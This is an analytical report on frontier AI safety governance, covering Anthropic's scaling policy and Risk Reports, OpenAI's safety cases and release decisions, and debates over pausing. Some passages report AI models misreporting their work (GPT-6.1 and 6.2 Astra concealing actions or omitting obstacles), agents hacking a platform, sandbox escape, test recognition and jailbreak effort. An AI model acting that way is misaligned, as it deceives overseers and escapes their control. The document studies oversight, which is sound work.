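If Anthropic finds that the whole industry poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other developers' systems, it must add a marginal-risk analysis to its report. In it, Anthropic compares its models and safeguards with those of other developers, explains how the comparison affected its conclusion, and sets out the benefits of continuing. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument about other developers' risk plays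 a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

Describing a safeguard in a Risk Report also commits Anthropic to either keep to that description or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The company can therefore replace a weak safeguard without waiting for a policy revision, but it can also weaken a safeguard and disclose the change afterwards.

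Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows the structure of a safety case. Anthropic makes eight claims to assess whether its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. One is that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. Anthropic supports this claim with four smaller ones, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. In each of the four, Anthropic concludes only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

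Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but not if they are all wrong for the same reason. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 10% before considering the evidence, and each of the four pieces halves the odds. If they are independent, the chance falls to about 0.7%. If all four rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave when nobody is testing them, they may be worth little more than one piece, which would leave the chance at about 5%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

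Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable, not hard commitments, and promises to report on whether it meets them. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal on 6 October. It tested an automated system against the results of bounties that ran from April to September.

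This goal was demanding and had a clear comparison, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. An earlier goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which the company did by April. Launching them did not prove that security had improved, and Anthropic then replaced this goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause

Anthropic justified dropping the promise by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

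The new policy still includes some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their safety. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the burden is comparable, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

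Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that worries it most. The burden of proof has also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Now a duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

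Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that the world has lost a useful warning, since a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also had an escape clause, which in the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

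In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because a company that relies on an escape clause has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They also value the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them.

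Williams and Freund's case for honesty is persuasive, but Anthropic could have been honest and still kept more of the promise. For example, it could have made pausing the default and required the board to publish its reasons for each exception. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level and setting minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

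In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He also called for a law that would let regulators block releases and internal training when the risk is unacceptable, which partly answers the complaint about regulation.

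Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so the delay shows that a company can stop without a rule requiring it. A delay of at least six weeks is substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging a decision to resume.

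### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it difficult to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

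The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training, containing and monitoring models. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track whether it recognises tests, and set limits that block further progress if exceeded. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitors should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

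A reviewer could check most of these measures one by one, but they would amount to a safety case only if OpenAI also argued that together they keep the risk acceptable. For example, OpenAI might claim that if an agent escaped from its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the monitor would alert staff early enough for them to stop it. OpenAI would then need evidence of how quickly agents can do damage and how quickly staff respond.

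The September guidelines did not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and set out three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before advancing to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on monitoring and isolation, including a ban on live internet access. As models gain more access, it relies more on their alignment and on other controls. OpenAI therefore can't simply reuse one stage's argument for the next, because that argument may depend on restrictions it is about to lift.

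OpenAI has also kept an explicit commitment to stop. In September, it promised to slow or halt developing or deploying systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The test at each stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, so the commitment still depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

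### No agreed pass mark

The terms "strong argument" and "sufficient" don't specify how much evidence a developer needs. In the biological weapons example, testers made 1,000 attempts to get round the filters and all failed. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by real users would produce about 30 successes. Two reviewers who both require a strong argument could disagree about whether these tests are enough. One might accept them because a single success gives only part of the help a novice needs, while the other might ask for ten times as many.

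Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until then, an argument is usually both written and approved by employees of the company that wants to go ahead. Anthropic asks staff to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report and promises to put significant effort into making the case that its models are dangerous. These measures should help, but Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

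The August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may notice errors that people miss, but because it is one of Anthropic's own models, it is a poor independent check on whether those models are trustworthy. The policy warns that as AI systems do more of the research behind risk assessments, developers will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

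Outside reviewers may accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Without an agreed standard, it is unclear whether such an argument has passed. A developer that reaches the right conclusion by a faulty method may rely on that method again for a more dangerous model.

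### When every company's marginal risk is small

Marginal-risk reasoning can justify releasing a model even when the total risk is very high. Suppose five companies sell models that would be equally useful to a terrorist, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% a year with these models on sale and would be 1% without them. If one company withdrew its model, most would-be attackers would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 4.9%. Each company could truthfully say that its model adds 0.1 percentage points. These contributions add up to 0.5 points, but the five models together add 4 points, so 3.5 points are missing from the companies' marginal-risk figures.

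Each company's calculation is correct as long as its rivals would carry on whatever it did, and the main dispute is over whether they would. Anthropic fears that they would. But a pause might persuade other companies or governments that the danger is real, and a decision to continue gives rivals another reason not to stop. A calculation that treats others' behaviour as fixed leaves out both effects.

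The reasoning also works better for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who can't use one model can often use another, but if a company's own AI systems sabotage its research, the danger comes from those particular systems. Suppose each of five companies had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk would be about 4.9%, or about 3.9% if one company stopped. Stopping would therefore remove nearly all of that company's 1% risk from the total, unless its rivals took greater risks in response.

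Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is limited. This prevents it from presenting a small marginal risk as proof that its models are safe. However, Anthropic has to do the additional analysis only if it itself concludes that the industry-wide risk is high, and it needs approval from the board and the Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in its decision.

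Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same public reaction as a pause. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave some indication of how people respond when a company warns of grave danger but carries on. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement on the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it. The listing raised more than $81 billion, a record.

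## Who decides: accountable roles and room for discretion

A developer's safety framework sets out which roles are responsible for deciding whether a safety argument is strong enough for a release to go ahead, and for the work leading up to that decision. Some people in these roles only advise, while others make the decision, can overrule it, or are told about it afterwards.

### From the experts to the board

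At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the company then collects comments from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. The procedure does not cover what happens if the two disagree.

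The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal comments after approval. They take part in the decision only in the marginal-risk cases that need their approval. The board has more say over the policy itself, since it approves changes after consulting the Trust.

The Trust's other powers can expose a bad decision or replace the directors who tolerated it, but probably not in time to stop a particular release. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust was to have five members with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually be able to select and remove a majority of the directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to require an outside review of a Risk Report and reject the company's choice of reviewers.

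Anthropic makes many decisions between Risk Reports. If it starts using a riskier model internally during that time, the next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This makes the company revisit its judgement as well as its procedure, although the same two people approve the report.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, staff compile a report on a model's capabilities and, if the model needs safeguards, a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend deployment, more tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group's participation. The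 board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

Anthropic's policy does not mention a board power to reverse decisions, but a board can normally overrule its chief executive. It matters more whether the directors learn of a decision in time to reverse it, and neither company's document requires them to review an ordinary release beforehand.

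OpenAI's arrangements may also have changed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of its framework in August. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which it described as part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The wording does not make clear whether these reviews are optional.

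Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council then review and approve the plan. These councils have decision-making power, but the company can choose which of them to use, and no single person is accountable for the result.

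| Company | Role | Power over an ordinary release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subject experts and internal reviewers | Advise |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hear afterwards; must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designated person | Decides, with or without the group's advice |
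| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and demand information |
| OpenAI | Board | May overrule |
| Google DeepMind | Review councils | Approve the response plan once a model reaches an early-warning threshold |

### What a role adds to a procedure

Someone has to interpret even a detailed procedure. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If a new model does slightly better on most tests and much better on one, employees could reasonably disagree about whether the duty applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the officer can settle the question and apply the same reading next time. OpenAI's advisory group has a narrower interpretive role, with the final say when it is unclear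 whether the framework covers a model.

The officer also approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. Combining these jobs helps the officer know the evidence well enough to notice when a rule does not fit the case. But an officer under pressure could read a clause narrowly, approve a release on that basis, and then be the first to hear a complaint about it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having the officer record each important interpretation and the reasons for it, so that a reviewer could check whether interpretations become more lenient when a launch is near.

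An accountable role also gives outsiders someone to blame. Staff who follow a checklist can truthfully say, even after a disaster, that they did what the procedure required. Someone who has accepted the remaining risk can't say this as easily, so they have a reason to question the evidence before signing. Sharing the decision weakens this incentive because each person may rely on the other's caution. OpenAI's document makes responsibility clearer than Anthropic's does because one person accepts the risk, but outsiders may not know whom the chief executive has designated.

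Advisers need some independence from the person who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated person appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, with reappointments to preserve experience. But a member who often recommends delay could also lose the seat within a year.

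The advisory group depends on other employees for its evidence. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned a single Preparedness team to test models and report to the group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. If so, it matters a great deal whether Jain's office combines the separate findings before they reach the advisory group.

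### Reporting breaches and auditing from inside

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has broken its own policy. In 2025, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets them choose between recipients. At least one must be an executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one must be a board member.

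Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are separate from the protection whistleblowers have by law.

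Staff also need enough information to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. It now promises the full version to at least 200 people and a minimally redacted one to the rest. The company said some important information was too sensitive to share so widely as it grew. OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material, and can raise concerns under a separate company policy.

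These channels are better at catching breaches than bad judgement. An employee who thinks a release followed every rule but was still reckless may have no breach to report. At Anthropic, such an employee can criticise the draft Risk Report, and the board and the Trust will see the internal comments. This is a useful route for dissent, although the comments ordinarily reach the board and the Trust only after the decision.

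An internal audit function could look for problems without waiting for someone to complain. In many large companies, internal auditors check whether controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. At an AI developer, they could compare the safeguards described in a written risk assessment with those in operation, and interview staff about disagreements that the final document left out. For months, traffic from outside contractors bypassed Anthropic's biological classifiers. An auditor who traced every route to the models might have found the gap sooner, without needing to know any biology.

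Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but it does not specify that the reviewers must be independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's advisory group both oversees adherence to the company's framework and recommends whether to release models, so it may have to review its own work. An auditor who reported to the board and had no part in building models or approving releases would have less reason to overlook a failure.

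Internal audit can be hard to staff, because few people understand frontier models well enough to do it and a company might prefer to have them work on safeguards. Auditors without this expertise could check only whether the paperwork is complete. Even expert auditors would still be employees with an interest in the company's success. Internal audit therefore works best as a supplement to outside review, though it has the advantage that auditors can examine systems throughout the year. Its value would depend heavily on whether the board could protect the auditors' jobs and budget from the executives they criticise.

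### How much OpenAI's framework obliges

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves to discretion. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier or harder for people. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate refuses entry. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because people can't work around them. They applied this scheme to the powers of OpenAI's leadership, its advisory group and the board's committee, and compared the risks the framework covers with 24 categories of AI risk listed by MIT researchers.

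They concluded that the framework:

- requests tests for only a small minority of AI risks and demands none
- encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm
- allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so

The last finding is the strongest, because the framework lets the chief executive appoint the advisers, reject their recommendations or decide without them. But the framework's provision on other developers is more restrictive than the summary suggests. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protections, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

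The other findings depend more on how Coggins and colleagues classified the text. OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its operations. Coggins and colleagues say this encourages the deployment of medium-level models, though it seems more accurate to say it allows it. Their list of 24 categories also includes discrimination and environmental harm, which there is good reason to cover in policies other than one on catastrophic risk. It is more worrying that the framework treats long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without requiring systematic tests.

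They argue that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the finding does not help to distinguish a strict framework from a lax one. They also apply the standard unevenly. The only provision they class as a refusal is the one that prevents the advisory group from blocking the chief executive, but if a PDF cannot demand a test, it should not be able to refuse the group a veto either.

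Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board is an effective check, partly because they believed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, jointly led its safety committee. They relied on an announcement from May 2024, but OpenAI had removed him from the committee that September. Their stronger reason is that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Directors may hesitate to overrule a chief executive if they expect investors and employees to take his side.

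They acknowledge that they studied one document and three sets of decision-makers, and did not systematically examine how regulation or competition affects what OpenAI does. They therefore can't show that OpenAI's framework is more permissive than its rivals'. An analysis of the text also can't show how the company uses its discretion, which may also lead it to be more cautious than the text requires.

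### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it had not accurately disclosed its actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

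Neither account states whether Altman made the decision himself or delegated it, whether the advisory group made a recommendation, or whether the board's committee reviewed the matter. Jain gave the public explanation, but under the 2025 framework the head of safety makes the final decision only if the chief executive delegates it.

The standard is also unclear, because Jain's "bar" has no published definition. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had tied its warning about Astra's cyber capabilities to a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Anyone could look up that threshold and argue about whether the evidence met it.

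OpenAI may have been applying its framework. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so a model does not cross them by being disobedient or dishonest. But once a model crosses one, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model's misbehaviour as well as malicious users. The framework suggests that the company could support its case for release with evidence that the model reliably follows instructions and shows little sign of deception. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable in cybersecurity as its predecessor, which had reached the "Critical" level, poor results on these points could have undermined that case.

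Alternatively, OpenAI may have been applying a separate standard for its products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users in a chapter on alignment, separate from the one on the Preparedness Framework. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain describing an "extremely high bar" for models the company ships to users. Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, which suggests an overall judgement more than a fixed pass mark. This explanation seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence for it is thin.

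The next release did not clarify the standard. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one Jain had found in GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model had to match GPT-6 Astra on every test, GPT-6.2 Astra should have failed too. OpenAI may have judged that this fault was milder or that improvements elsewhere made up for it.

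Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a cautious decision. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, when it had a strong commercial reason to present a new model. But outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard in November. To let them check, OpenAI would have to identify the two evaluations, publish the scores of all three Astra models, and name the person who made each decision.

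## How written commitments affect the judgement of those they bind

A published standard for releasing the Astra models would also have affected how people inside OpenAI weighed the evidence, and people have long disputed whether such effects are good or bad. Supporters of written commitments argue that they create urgency, get departments with different priorities to work towards one goal, and make it harder for managers to talk themselves into a launch. Opponents argue that staff start to aim to satisfy the wording, neglect whatever it leaves out, and become reluctant to admit that a burdensome duty applies. Other critics think the commitments never bound anyone.

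The most detailed first-hand account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and later led the writing of version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), posted the day the new version came out, he credits the old policy with one clear achievement and blames it for several distortions. Karnofsky saw these effects from the inside, but he was also defending a change he had pushed for over the previous year, and he is married to one of Anthropic's founders. Much of the evidence on both sides therefore comes from an interested party writing about a single company.

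### Urgency and coordination

Karnofsky's first goal for these policies was to make companies hurry to get protections ready. A company that has said it is unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections will be embarrassed if they are not ready in time. He thought this embarrassment would be enough, even if the company could technically break its word. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

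He believes this worked for jailbreaks, and that Anthropic's models now resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because of pressure from the policy.

The classifiers needed work from people across the company as well as from researchers. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and ensure that partners offering the models on other platforms used the same protections. These people had different managers and disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some would have worked on the problem and others would not, and the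 result would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The policy gave them a goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that affected it.

This account is plausible. Blocking a small number of weapons-related requests earns a company little and annoys some paying customers, so a business would not normally put so much effort into it. The coordination was still imperfect, since traffic from outside contractors bypassed the classifiers for months.

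It is less clear how much safer the models became. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied to Karnofsky that people could get round the protections of basically any model in about ten hours. That delay would be a minor inconvenience for someone who spends months making a weapon. Habryka admitted that he had thought about the question for only about five hours, and that nobody had published an easy "universal" jailbreak, one that works for any request.

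The lack of a universal jailbreak matters more if an attacker has to find new jailbreaks often. If a weapon-maker had 100 questions and needed ten hours to find a new jailbreak for each, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about six months full-time. If one jailbreak worked for all of them, it would take ten hours. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got. His account is good evidence that a commitment can redirect a company's effort, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks were the best place to direct it.

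A duty to explain decisions is a milder kind of commitment, and it may also have limited motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, staff wrote a report explaining to the board and the public why they believed the protections met the standard. Karnofsky found that the company learned where its protections were weakest by writing it. Later, when someone proposed exempting a customer or changing a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain this in the next update. They could still make the change if they thought it was right, but they had to be willing to defend it. This duty had fewer side effects than anything else Karnofsky describes, probably because it did not specify what the company should decide.

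### Effort follows the listed safeguards

The policy's security standard also led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good and the limits were a reasonable bet. But he worries that the company neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. For example, an attacker with an employee's password might tamper with training data without copying any weights, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop this.

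Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover such people, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard on that reading even without the limits on outgoing data.

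From this, Karnofsky concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. He gives the example of a runner who gets a faster time by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record. Anthropic had instead worked out its targets by asking what would make the risk low, without first checking whether it could meet them.

Karnofsky also warns that people who consider a safeguard unreasonable will try to satisfy its letter and ignore its spirit. This is a common problem with targets. For instance, a team that has to fix 95% of reported flaws within a week may classify difficult flaws as something else. But he presents this mainly as a general risk and doesn't describe a clear case at Anthropic. His evidence that the policy diverted effort is more specific, although the security team might not otherwise have spent its time on the small improvements he has in mind.

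### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

The old policy caused more trouble when Anthropic began to prepare for the safety level after ASL-3, which people generally understood would require it to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. The leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar.

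As a result, the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Under the policy, Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage, and he thought that a pause by one company would bring little public benefit. But he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

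A simple model shows how this pressure works. Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability p that its AI model has crossed a threshold. If the firm misses a real crossing, it loses L. If it declares the threshold crossed, it must carry out duties that cost C and prevent the loss. A firm that considers only its own interests will declare the crossing if p × L is greater than C. The table shows what happens when p is 30% and L is 10.

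| Cost of the duties (C) | Expected loss from staying silent (p × L) | Does the firm declare? | Probability above which it would declare (C ÷ L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 10% |
| 6 | 3 | No | 60% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, and only the cost of the duties differs. If the firm's policy requires a declaration whenever p is above 5%, the firm has a reason to break the rule when p is between 5% and 10% if the duties are cheap, and between 5% and 60% if they are expensive.

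The firm might not notice that it was breaking the rule, because it estimates p itself. If C were 2.5, the firm would make a declaration at an estimate of 30% but not at 24%, and an uncertain estimate can shift by that much without anyone lying. A commitment that stops managers from arguing about what to do once a model crosses the threshold may therefore lead them to argue about whether it has crossed.

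L also includes only the firm's own loss. If missing the threshold would cost society 1,000, the expected loss to society is 300, far more than the 6 that the duties cost. One way to close this gap is to penalise firms for staying silent. Suppose an outside reviewer has a 50% chance of discovering that the firm should have made a declaration, and being caught costs the firm 8. The firm's expected loss from staying silent is then 3 + 4 = 7, so it declares even when C is 6.

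The model illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because its numbers are invented and real companies do not decide by formula. Some staff would also insist on an honest declaration whatever the consequences.

Companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it had the safeguards ready, which fits the model. In November 2026, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, by which time meeting it no longer obliged the company to stop. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0's wording of this threshold came from the way Anthropic had measured the highest research threshold in its old policy. Staff had expected to need protection against state-backed thieves at that level. Perhaps Anthropic would have been slower to make the announcement under the old policy, but its AI systems had also become much more capable, and it had investors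 to inform.

OpenAI's finding that Astra was "Critical" is some evidence against the model, since the company accepted stricter controls and a restricted launch as a result. But it was able to release Astra within days, so its duties were far less burdensome than a pause of several years would have been for Anthropic.

A defender of strict thresholds could reply that a duty should sometimes be burdensome, since one that never requires a sacrifice doesn't constrain anyone. If a company is too tempted to misjudge its own models, someone else should judge them, and the duty can stay. Karnofsky answers that the duty itself was a mistake. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone during this period would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He may be right, but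 his argument is about whether pausing alone would help. The duty would distort the company's judgement even if pausing were the best thing for the world.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Version 3, which separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, also started a dispute about trust. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, the employees contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities, and told him to hold the company to its thresholds.

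Some employees also told Habryka that Anthropic would protect its weights against state-backed hackers or pause if it could not. He considered such protection unachievable and told them so. He thinks their confidence did harm outside the company, because people who argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China assumed that American companies could prevent China from stealing their models. Those people might have chosen a different strategy if they had known otherwise.

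Habryka gave one public example, in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger replied that he had been correcting a claim about the text, which did state the conditions, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes the promise under a clause in its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger is right about what the text contained, but someone who asks when a company would pause usually wants to know what it will do, and they could not learn that from the text alone.

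In response to similar complaints, Karnofsky said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He was also surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had relied on it. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself was consistent. METR's original proposal had included an escape clause, and Karnofsky had presented the policies mainly as a route to regulation.

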